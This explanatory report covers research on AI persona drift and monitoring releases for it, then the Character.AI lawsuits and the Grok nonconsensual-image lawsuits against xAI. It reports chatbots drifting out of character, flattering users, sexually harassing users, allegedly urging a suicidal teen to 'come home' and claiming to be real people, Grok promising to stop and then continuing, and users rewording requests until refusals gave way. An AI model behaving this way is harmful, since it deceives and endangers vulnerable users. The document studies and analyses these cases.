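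Their main comparison covers 23 models from 10 organisations and uses one real session with 1,242 user turns. At each of 12 points, the team copied the session so far, put the probes to the copy and then threw it away, so the questions could not affect the original. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is

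drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, so its gap was 0.83. A positive gap means the real session moved the model away from the usual assistant manner.

The gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +1.00 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, although the team tested Kimi at only one point. The team counted gaps of at least 0.30 in either direction. Seventeen of the 23 models had one, and all 17 had moved away from the assistant manner. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of its gap.

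A small gap does not always mean a steady assistant. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already answering personally and had little room to fall. The scores also depend on the assumption that a good assistant disclaims preferences. If a developer is happy for its model to have a favourite programming language, answering "Python" changes the model's manner but is not drift from the intended behaviour.

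When the team asked for a single command and nothing else, four Claude models broke the format 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points more often after the real session. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote much longer replies.

The change often came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, while Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 and 0.68 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions the team collected, the gap did not grow as the work went on.

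Two features of the study make the exact numbers less certain. All 23 models read a session that Claude had produced, so most of them were reacting to another model's words. The scores also varied by judge. On the full set of sessions with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 across five judges. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most, so the ranking is more reliable than any single figure. Newer models are not always steadier. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

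### What brought the persona back

Ding and colleagues tried several remedies. The one they recommend, which they call an anchor, is a short exchange placed just before the probe, consisting of a reminder that the model is an AI assistant and an example of a correctly formatted answer. It brought nearly all the models they tested close to the top score. They compared it with other inserted text on Claude Sonnet 5:

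| Text inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| The anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions stated twice, without the example | 2.99 |

Repeating the instructions worked as well as the anchor, and even an unrelated exchange helped a little. But the anchor includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the probes are questions about its preferences, so part of the recovery may just be the model following a fresh instruction.

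Restating the goal of the session worked less well, and its effect faded. Compaction, in which the coding tool replaces the older part of a long session with a summary, made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 cases. Pushing Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis restored its position on the axis, but its answers scored slightly worse. This shows that a model can look normal on the axis while still answering out of character. It doesn't refute Lu and colleagues' results, since they found that capping had to cover several layers and Ding and colleagues pushed at only one.

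Reminders also help models that play an assigned character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,200 conversations in which models played students with ADHD. Without reminders, the symptoms the characters showed fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale over 28 turns. After the first reminders, repeating the full character description slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. The short reminder had no clear effect on characters with moderate symptoms, perhaps because it gave the model too little information. Waiting for signs of drift before giving a reminder worked no better overall than following a fixed schedule.

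Reminders that named the behaviour that had slipped worked best, slowing the decline by 87%. That figure probably overstates their benefit, because the model that wrote them had access to the character's scores on the same 18 questionnaire items that the judges used to measure drift, so the reminders were partly tailored to the test.

### Where long conversations settle

Drift may level off instead of growing without limit. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared several models' next-word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a steady reference. They then fitted a line to show how the difference, *D*, changes from one turn to the next:

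change in *D* = *a* + *bD*.

If *b* is negative, *D* tends towards −*a*/*b*. With *a* = 4 and *b* = −0.2, that level is 20, so a model would be expected to drift up by 2 on the next turn if it were at 10 and down by 2 if it were at 30. The team estimated a level of 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B without reminders and 17.6 with them, though drift sometimes resumed after a reminder.

Drift can stabilize at a bad level, and these conversations were short, with only eight turns in one of the two tasks. In the study by Leins and colleagues, characters were still losing their traits at turn 28. The two studies measure different things, so it is too early to say that drift generally levels off.

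Where a conversation ends up also depends on which models are talking. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. Often, one model changed more than the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least and led its partners to comment on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed most. Some models made their partners more flattering.

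Ko and Geiping also mention a case that Anthropic described in 2025. Most conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy answered the other's warmth with slightly more warmth, much as Grok's replies could make a hostile thread harsher. People vary more than copies of a model do and can change the subject, so conversations with people may not settle into one pattern as reliably.

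### From one conversation to every user

All of these experiments measure drift within single conversations. They show that a persona can drift without malice, but not how that drift reaches other users. Spreading to other users requires another mechanism, such as training on chats or ratings.

Shared drift should instead show up when a tester compares fresh chats with successive releases. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, provide a suitable method. They send a fixed set of prompts to a running model several times each and turn the answers into embeddings. They then compare the old answers (*X*) with the new ones (*Y*) using a statistic called energy distance:

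2 × (average distance between *X* and *Y*) − (average distance within *X*) − (average distance within *Y*).

Suppose old and new answers are 0.30 apart on average, while old answers differ from each other by 0.20 and new ones by 0.24. Doubling the first number and subtracting the other two gives 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16. To test whether this could be chance, the team shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random and counts how often the random groups differ as much. In trials, the method detected a change of model or version at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words.

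Leshin and colleagues designed the method to detect any change, including a switch of hardware, so a developer would need to add probes about the persona. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simpler statistic, the share of test requests that get a different type of outcome from a new version, such as an answer instead of a refusal. The paper notes that this misses changes in the content of answers. It could have missed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, because flattering and ordinary replies both count as answers. A persona test therefore also needs to score answers for traits such as sycophancy, against the developer's published specification.

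Testing only fresh chats can miss drift, since a new version may start well but drift further than the old one by the fifteenth turn. Developers could replay the same therapy-like and coding conversations with every release and compare the gap in drift between the two types. They should also vary the users, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings misbehaved only with the 2% of users who were vulnerable.

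Outsiders can run many of these tests on any model they can query, but few do. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that regulators may assess a model once and assume the API keeps serving it, while third parties leave most LLM APIs unmonitored.

Even a clear difference between releases would not show that users caused it, because a developer usually changes several things at once. The developer could test this by training two versions that differ only in whether the training included users' chats or ratings, then giving both the same probes. Meta did something similar when it compared chatbots trained with different weights on heart reactions. Outsiders can't run that comparison on a commercial model because they don't have the training data or the users' ratings.

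## Characters written by users: Character.AI and the lawsuits

On Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and imagined companions, users write most of the personas. A user describes a character in a few lines and publishes it for others to talk to. The app's maker, Character Technologies, supplies the language model. Several families sued the company after children died or came to harm, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The best-known case settled before any court decided whether the app had caused a death or how much it mattered who had written the characters.

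### How a user-written character works

To create a character in 2024, an author filled in a short form with a name, a picture, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting to open each chat, and a longer "definition", usually containing sample dialogue. The model reads this text along with the conversation and continues in the character's voice. The author can keep the character private, share it by link or make it public.

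Suppose someone creates a character called Marta, a "gruff but kind" innkeeper, with a greeting and two lines of sample dialogue. A visitor tells Marta that their dog has died. The author wrote nothing about dogs or grief, so the model has to make up a reply, taking its tone from the author's text and everything else from its training and the conversation.

| Part of the character | Who controls it |
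|---|---|
| Name, description, greeting and sample dialogue | The author |
| Replies after the greeting | The company's model, guided by the author's text and the visitor's messages |
| The model, its training and its filters | The company |
| Age limits, warnings and removal | The company |
| Places on the home page and in search results | The company |
| Access to other people's chats with the character | The company, since authors cannot read them |

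Authors do not fully control even the persona. Megan Garcia, the mother who brought the best-known lawsuit, alleged that characters in her lawyers' tests behaved sexually despite instructions not to. That is plausible, because Meta's early models broke their characters' instructions in about a quarter of cases, by Meta's own count. Character.AI can also change the model that runs a character. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Colin Adams, on a cost-saving switch from developing its own models to post-training openly available ones. After such a switch, Marta may behave differently even though her author has changed nothing.

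People who chat with a character also shape it. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, collected 267,736 posts and comments made on the app's Reddit forum between October 2022 and March 2025, and used a language model to help analyse 22,374 discussions. They identified five motives for using the app, three expectations about how characters should communicate, and four strategies by which users and characters build each other's identities. They describe users as both performers, who play a part in the story, and directors, who steer the character. The team collected the forum's top-ranking posts, so the study shows what people do with characters better than it shows how often they do it.

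The company's ranking determines which characters most people meet. Ma and colleagues report that users had created 18 million characters by 2025, and that people find them through a "Featured" tab, themed categories and a search page that highlights trending ones. A page with room for 100 characters shows one in every 180,000. If past chats help a character to trend, a small early lead can also grow. In a hypothetical case, two similar characters have had 60 and 40 chats, and the app promotes only the leader, which brings it another 1,000. The totals are then 1,060 and 40, though visitors never compared the two. Any ranking by popularity has this tendency, and it favors characters that people keep talking to, whether or not the chats are good for those people.

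### What Garcia alleged

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. That October she sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarised her allegations in an order on the defendants' motions to dismiss. The court had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so its summary is not a finding.

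According to Garcia, Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He mostly talked to characters based on Daenerys and Rhaenyra Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He also talked to a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged loving messages with the Daenerys character, which asked him to come home to it. He died shortly afterwards.

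The order does not identify who wrote the Daenerys character, and Garcia did not sue any character's author. According to the order, the app offers both the company's default characters and custom ones created by users. The order also repeats Garcia's allegation that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

### What the court decided in May 2025

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the company's motion drew on a long line of cases in which courts threw out negligence and product claims against media and technology companies. Judge Anne Conway accepted part of this argument, holding that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert its customers' rights.

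But the company also had to show that the model's output was speech. Conway thought it had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why the comparisons fitted. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

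That left the question open, so TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* goes too far in reporting a ruling that free speech protections cannot apply to a chatbot. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points to the words "at this stage" and finds the speech discussion weak. The free-speech organisation FIRE, which supported the company's request for an immediate appeal, calls that discussion cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

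User-written characters make Barrett's question harder. The user who wrote the character made an expressive choice about its persona, but nobody chose the individual replies. A court could reasonably protect the user's description of the character as speech and still treat a reply to a distressed child differently.

The second dispute was whether the app is a product. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took care. The company argued that it provides a service. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, but some treat the software that delivers them as a product. A Florida court had done so with Lyft's app, in a case where the plaintiff claimed that the app distracted a driver who then hit someone.

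Conway drew the same line, holding that Character.AI is a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects she listed were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting tools, characters' human mannerisms (such as typing "Uhm"), and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

| Claim or defendant | Result |
|---|---|
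| Strict product liability | Could proceed, for defects in the app only |
| Negligence | Could proceed, because Garcia alleged a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Failure to warn | Could proceed |
| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sexual activity online | Could proceed, since neither side had argued the point in any depth |
| Deceptive trade practices | Could proceed, over characters that insisted they were real people |
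| Unjust enrichment from fees and data | Could proceed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed for good |
| Google, as maker of a component and for aiding and abetting | Could proceed |
| The two founders | Stayed in the case for the time being, but could challenge the court's jurisdiction again |

The ruling settled the product question for this case only, and other courts can disagree. Conway noted that courts are split on whether social media platforms are products. The ruling did not find that the app was defective, that anyone had been careless, or that the app had caused Sewell's death. It also did not discuss Section 230, the statute that shields online services from liability for what others post.

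The distinction between app and expression is clear in the Lyft case, where the complaint was that a driver looked at a screen. It is much less clear for a chatbot, because the company's design of the model determines the words. "Uhm" is both a design feature and something a character says. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", but it is hard to accept that this is true of every defect on her list. Even a perfect age check, for example, would have let a 14-year-old in, because the app was rated for ages 12 and up before August 2024. The check could have helped only if the company had also given teenagers a safer version.

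Garcia would have faced these problems at trial. US courts usually judge a design by one of two tests. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and many parents would be surprised that their child could have a romance with a character on a storytelling app. Under the second, it is defective if a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. Under either test, she would also have had to show that the defect caused the death, which would be difficult where a child had other troubles and used other technology.

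### The settlement, limits on minors and Kentucky's lawsuit

There was no trial. The company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. A settlement is not a finding of fault, so her account of how the app affected her son remains an allegation.

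By then the company had changed the app. It added pop-ups pointing users to mental health resources, and in late 2025 it moved to stop under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with characters, though they could still create one-off stories and videos. The restriction applied to every character, whoever had written it, and no character's author could have imposed it. Under US evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement to prove that an earlier design was defective, but can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies that.

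Kentucky sued the company in state court on 8 January 2026. The complaint (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026) alleges that Character.AI encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation and psychological manipulation, and exposes minors to sexual conduct, violence and drug use. An unredacted version followed in October. No court has tested these allegations either. As a parent, Garcia had to connect the app to one death, while a state can point to a pattern across many users and ask a court to change how the company operates.

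Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice that a large group of attorneys general from other states filed in the bankruptcy court on 14 October. They asserted that the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment despite knowing it posed serious risks. They reserved the right to object to a sale but did not yet object.

### What the bankruptcy means for people with claims

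Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The costs were probably a larger problem than the families' lawsuits or regulatory pressure. According to Adams's declaration to the court, reported by 404 Media and relayed in Bot Mutiny, the company's best month brought in $5.3 million from all sources, about half its average monthly spending on computing in 2025. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month.

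A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, so people with claims first face a delay. Regulators can usually continue cases that enforce public safety laws, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy.

Second, a new owner may acquire the app without the old liabilities. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the court agrees, people with claims against the old company generally have to seek payment from the sale money instead of from the buyer.

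There may not be much money to pay the claims against Character.AI. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, its brand and its models, with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. If Disney pays entirely in cash, the total would be $44.7 million, but the company owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first.

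Injured users are normally unsecured creditors, who share what is left in proportion to their claims. If $10 million remained for $100 million of claims, a family with a valid claim of $5 million would get $500,000. Families still owed settlement money would probably be treated the same way. Insurance may add to these payments, but the early court papers that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not explain how the company will treat the lawsuits.

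People who have not sued yet are in a worse position. The company published its notice on 5 November and gave 18 November as the main deadline for objecting to the sale. A parent who first learns of a child's chats next year will have missed that deadline, but may still be able to sue the buyer. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some people pursue General Motors' successor over faulty ignition switches despite a similar sale, because the old company had not told them about a defect it knew or should have known about. But that court's rulings do not bind the Delaware court handling this case.

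Google and the founders have not filed for bankruptcy, so claims against them matter more now. Conway let Garcia's claims against Google proceed because she alleged that its technology and cloud services were essential to the app and that its staff knew the dangers. Another family would have to persuade its own judge to let similar claims proceed and then prove them.

The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026. If it approves them, the buyer will receive adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories, but no accounts belonging to under-18s. This exclusion is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of who is under 18, which was one of the things Garcia complained about.

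### "Users write the characters"

The company's best argument is that it gives people a tool for writing characters and can't be responsible for everything they write. It told Fortune (2025) that users create hundreds of thousands of characters every day. If the number were 300,000 and a moderator spent one minute on each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. Character Technologies had about 70 employees in 2025. It told Fortune that it had removed the offending characters the magazine flagged, and that it kept adding to a blocklist meant to stop users from creating such characters.

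This argument has force for a character that hardly anyone uses, but it is much weaker for one on the home page. The company can check the few hundred characters it promotes without reading all 300,000, and one moderator could check 480 in a shift. Software can screen the rest, as Meta's does when someone creates a character. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) suggests that Character.AI's own checks fell short. Shortly after Garcia sued, the magazine Futurism found many characters openly devoted to suicide, one of which discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line.

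The usual reply to the company is that it trains the model behind the characters, ranks them and profits from them. Training matters most, because the model writes nearly every word visitors read. Ranking matters a lot if the company recommended the character, but little if the visitor followed a friend's link. Profit matters least. The company earned money from subscriptions and, from mid-2025, advertising, but a bookshop also profits from books it didn't write. Profit does give the company a motive to keep people talking, which makes it harder to call the app's habit-forming features an accident.

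Character.AI's speech defence is also hard to reconcile with blaming the users who write the characters. Courts protect a platform's selection of other people's posts because the selection is itself expressive, so a company that claims this protection for its rankings is treating them as its own choices. Character.AI avoided this difficulty by relying on its users' right to listen, but that leaves its own role unclear, as noted on Goldman's blog.

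Evidence from Replika, Luka's companion chatbot, helps separate the author's influence from the company's. Users can choose the sort of relationship they want with the chatbot, but other users do not write its persona. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews posted on Google's app store from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 with negative sentiment. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human checkers rejected 240, leaving 800.

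Of those 800 reviews, 177 (22.1%) described persistent behaviour, 106 (13.2%) mentioned unwanted photos or photo requests from the chatbot, and 85 (10.6%) described safety measures that failed when users tried to stop the behaviour. Some users had asked for a purely platonic companion. Another 93 reviews (11.6%) complained of seductive or misleading marketing, which is a complaint against the company as well as the chatbot. These reviews don't show how users in general divide the blame, because people who post in an app store are already addressing the company.

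The 800 reviews are about 2% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all reviews collected, but neither figure measures how common the behaviour was. Most users never write a review, the team discarded the longest reviews, and it checked those flagged by the software more thoroughly than the rest. The study does show that a companion can pester people sexually without a third-party author telling it to. So when a user-written character does the same, the author's text isn't necessarily the cause.

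### When an author should share responsibility

Most authors deserve little or no blame for what their characters say. Someone who writes an affectionate queen for fans of a television series can't read the chats, doesn't know that one visitor is a lonely 14-year-old, and can't make the character stop the story and suggest calling for help. That author is more like the people who gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up than the trolls who dictated slurs to Tay. Character.AI was also very popular with teenagers, so some authors were probably children.

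An author who writes harm into a character bears real responsibility for it. Instructing a character to romanticise suicide or to pursue children sexually is a deliberate act, and publishing the character invites strangers to use it. The author is responsible even without foreseeing the exact replies. Copying a real person without consent is also the author's own wrong, committed before the model produces any text. An author who learns that a character is hurting people and leaves it online is to blame from then on, at least for failing to remove it.

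A character's public profile is poor evidence of what its creator intended. Futurism found suicide-themed characters, and the creators of some had promised "suicide prevention" and "mental health support" in the profiles. These creators may have hidden something worse in the characters' definitions, or they may have been sincere and the model failed to behave as they intended.

A fairly simple test could tell these apart. Someone with access to the system could send the same worrying messages to the original character, to a bland character on the same model, and to the original character on a different model. If the original character misbehaves on both models and the bland one doesn't, the author's text is probably responsible. If the bland one misbehaves too, the fault lies mainly with the company's model. Character Technologies has the character definitions, models and chat logs needed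 for this test, and if the sale goes through, most of them will belong to the buyer.

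## Grok's sexualised images and the lawsuits against xAI (2025–2026)

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures as public replies. Most of the people depicted were women, and some were children. Many had never talked to Grok, so they couldn't stop it by closing a chat or changing a setting. Several are now suing xAI, which blames the users who asked for the pictures.

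### How the requests spread

Accounts differ on when Grok could first edit photographs. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* dates the feature to December 2024, when only premium subscribers could use it. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) puts it after August 2025, when xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that could generate photorealistic nudity. In December 2025, xAI opened image generation to all X users.

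Baldocchi writes in *Defective by Design?* that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, believes the trend started with adult performers who asked Grok for sexual pictures of themselves. Other users then realised they could ask for such pictures of people who had not agreed.

Because the requests and results were public, each success showed onlookers what the account would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every altered picture prompts 1.5 new requests on average. If Grok grants 90% of requests, 100 requests lead to 135 in the next round and about 450 after five rounds. If it grants half, they lead to 75 in the next round and about 24 after five. A filter could therefore stop a trend even if it missed many individual requests. Hiding the replies from onlookers could also have slowed the trend.

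The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January were sexualised, and that about 23,000 appeared to depict children. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026) reports these figures from a complaint against xAI. Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, warns that the total may be inflated. Sexualised images are also not necessarily illegal.

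Belanger links the surge to Musk's post of a picture of himself in a bikini. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites a report that links the surge to a new editing feature. The post and the feature came so close together that it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

Public imitation does not explain every case, because users on X could not have copied some of the requests described in the lawsuits. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that a person they knew altered their photographs and traded the results privately online. Another plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok on pictures of her as a minor, and those images never appeared on X.

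### Drift, or a capability left unguarded?

If Grok would have granted the same request in November, the trend changed how often people asked but not Grok's persona. xAI had released a model that could produce sexual images and connected it to a public account, so most of what happened was probably because xAI had not put safeguards on that capability.

xAI's written rules make the intended behaviour hard to pin down. By July 2026 its acceptable use policy banned users from "undressing or nudifying real persons". But Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, reports that the January plaintiff quotes a published system prompt telling Grok it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions imposed them. The policy governs what users may ask for, while the prompt governs what Grok does. A company that forbids users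 to make a request, but does not tell its model to refuse it, has a weak claim that the model drifted when it complied.

Some of the cases may still involve drift. If xAI intended Grok to refuse and a user got it to comply by repeatedly rewording the request, the persona drifted in that conversation. Shared drift would require more, such as xAI training new versions on the pictures, which one of the lawsuits alleges.

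### Musk's posts and xAI's restrictions

Musk first treated the trend as a joke. He asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). On 2 January he posted "Poor Grok" with a laughing emoji. The bikini post advertised the feature to a huge audience, even though putting oneself in a bikini harms nobody. That could matter in court, because a person who actively encourages a legal wrong can sometimes be liable for inducement.

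An account friendly to Musk compared criticising Grok to blaming a pen for what it writes. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* recounts that Musk replied that users who made illegal pictures with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Neither comparison fits well. Someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, whereas these users had only an ordinary photograph and a request. xAI had also built Grok to turn down requests and publish results, which a pen cannot do.

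On 8 January xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. A paywall reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't change what Grok will make for those who pay. The company later said it had removed Grok's ability to make sexualised images and blocked them in certain jurisdictions. Baldocchi notes that the Associated Press then found that a free account in California could still produce them.

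xAI seems to have had few people to prevent this. Its safety team reportedly consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, draws attention to the mismatch.

### The lawsuits so far

No US court appears to have decided yet whether xAI is liable for the images. Much of the argument has been about where the cases should be heard.

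| Case | Filed in 2026 | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair against xAI | 15 January, New York | July: judge refused to pause the transfer to Texas |
| Class action for people depicted without consent | 23 January, California | September: judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Class action for people depicted as minors | 16 March, California | July: two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI |
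| xAI against Terry Harwood, a user | 14 July, Texas | Complaint filed |
| xAI against Minnesota's attorney general | 27 July, Minnesota | September: judge left the law in force, and xAI gave notice of an appeal |
| Class action for survivors of child sexual abuse | 26 August, California | Complaint filed |

St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges that Grok made sexualised pictures of her as an adult and as a child. She says it promised to stop and then made many more. The promise probably had no effect beyond the thread where Grok made it. xAI moved her case to federal court and sued her in Texas, arguing that X's user agreement barred her from suing in New York. In January, a judge denied her early request for an order against the company. In July, she was still asking an appeals court to stop the transfer, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge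 Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

A South Carolina woman filed the first class action. She had posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January, and the next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. More than a hundred people saw it over three days, and she says X refused to remove it. Her eleven claims include defective design, negligence, defamation and invasion of privacy.

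The case now has four plaintiffs, three of whom use X. xAI asked the court to move it to Texas, arguing that those three had agreed to terms that send lawsuits there when they clicked "Got it" on a notice and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which screen each person saw. xAI also asked to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. Judge Casey Pitts rejected both requests in September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

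Judges in the same California district have ruled differently on terms of service. Three had already enforced X's Texas clause. But in August, according to PPC Land, another held in a separate privacy case that the notice of terms on Grok's own sign-up page and chat screen was too inconspicuous to bind a user.

In their suit, the Tennessee teenagers claim that xAI left out safeguards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to prevent sexual images of real children. If they can prove this, it would be strong evidence that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. They also claim that xAI itself produced, possessed and distributed child sexual abuse material. A plaintiff who joined in July alleges that xAI reported her stepfather's activity but sent the authorities only the original photograph, not the thousands of images Grok had made from it.

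The August suit is the most relevant to drift. An abuse survivor alleges that Grok used real images of her abuse to generate new ones. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the suit also alleges that xAI reuses such outputs to train the chatbot. If that is true, users' requests helped produce training data that could make later versions of Grok better at generating such images, or more likely to produce them for anyone who asked. But the fact that an image is public on X does not prove that xAI trained on it. xAI's training records could settle the matter, and the plaintiff can seek them if the case proceeds.

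### Section 230 and the question of who made the picture

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Under the law, a provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. One picture can therefore have two providers, and a service has no protection for content it helped to create.

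The leading test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision by the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The website matched people who wanted to share a home. It made them choose answers from set menus about their sex, sexual orientation and children, then used the answers to decide which listings they saw. It also gave them an open comment box.

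The court held that Section 230 did not protect the compulsory questions or the sorting, because the site had materially contributed to the alleged discrimination. Section 230 did cover the open comments, even discriminatory ones, because users wrote them freely. The site eventually won after the court decided that housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate, but that decision left the material contribution test in place.

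A material contribution must concern what makes the content illegal. The court gave the example of an editor who deletes "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal an artwork. That editor is responsible for the libel because the deletion created it, while an editor who only corrects the spelling is not responsible.

The plaintiffs' case against xAI resembles the example of the deleted "not", because the sexual content appears only after Grok alters a user's innocent photograph. Grok's account then posts the result. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports the August plaintiff's argument that xAI designed Grok to make such alterations and then published the images directly to X. On this view, the picture is xAI's own content, so Section 230 does not apply.

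Under the best opposing reading, which relies on the same test, the user makes the picture unlawful by deciding to sexualise a real person without consent. Grok would use much the same process for a lawful edit, such as adding a hat. The *Roommates.com* court said that a service does not become a content provider by offering neutral tools that people use for illegal ends, and xAI could argue that an image model is such a tool, like photo-editing software.

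The plaintiffs have the better argument in most of these cases, though xAI's is reasonable. Grok generated the body from a few words, whereas a user of ordinary editing software has to draw it or paste it in. The statute also does not require a picture to have only one creator. xAI's position is strongest where a user kept rewording a request until Grok stopped refusing, and weakest where the company's own instructions removed limits on adult content.

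Courts have not yet settled whether Section 230 protects platforms that offer generative AI. Baldocchi writes that it does, but Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, more accurately treats it as an open question whether a model creates its output or only hosts it. The dispute over Texas as the venue could affect the answer, because *Roommates.com* binds federal trial courts in California but not in Texas.

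The plaintiffs may not need to win this argument on every claim. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because their complaint was about Snap's own design rather than anything a user had posted. Section 230 also has an exception for some sex-trafficking claims. The Tennessee teenagers have brought a claim under trafficking law, but they would still have to show that xAI's conduct met its demanding requirements.

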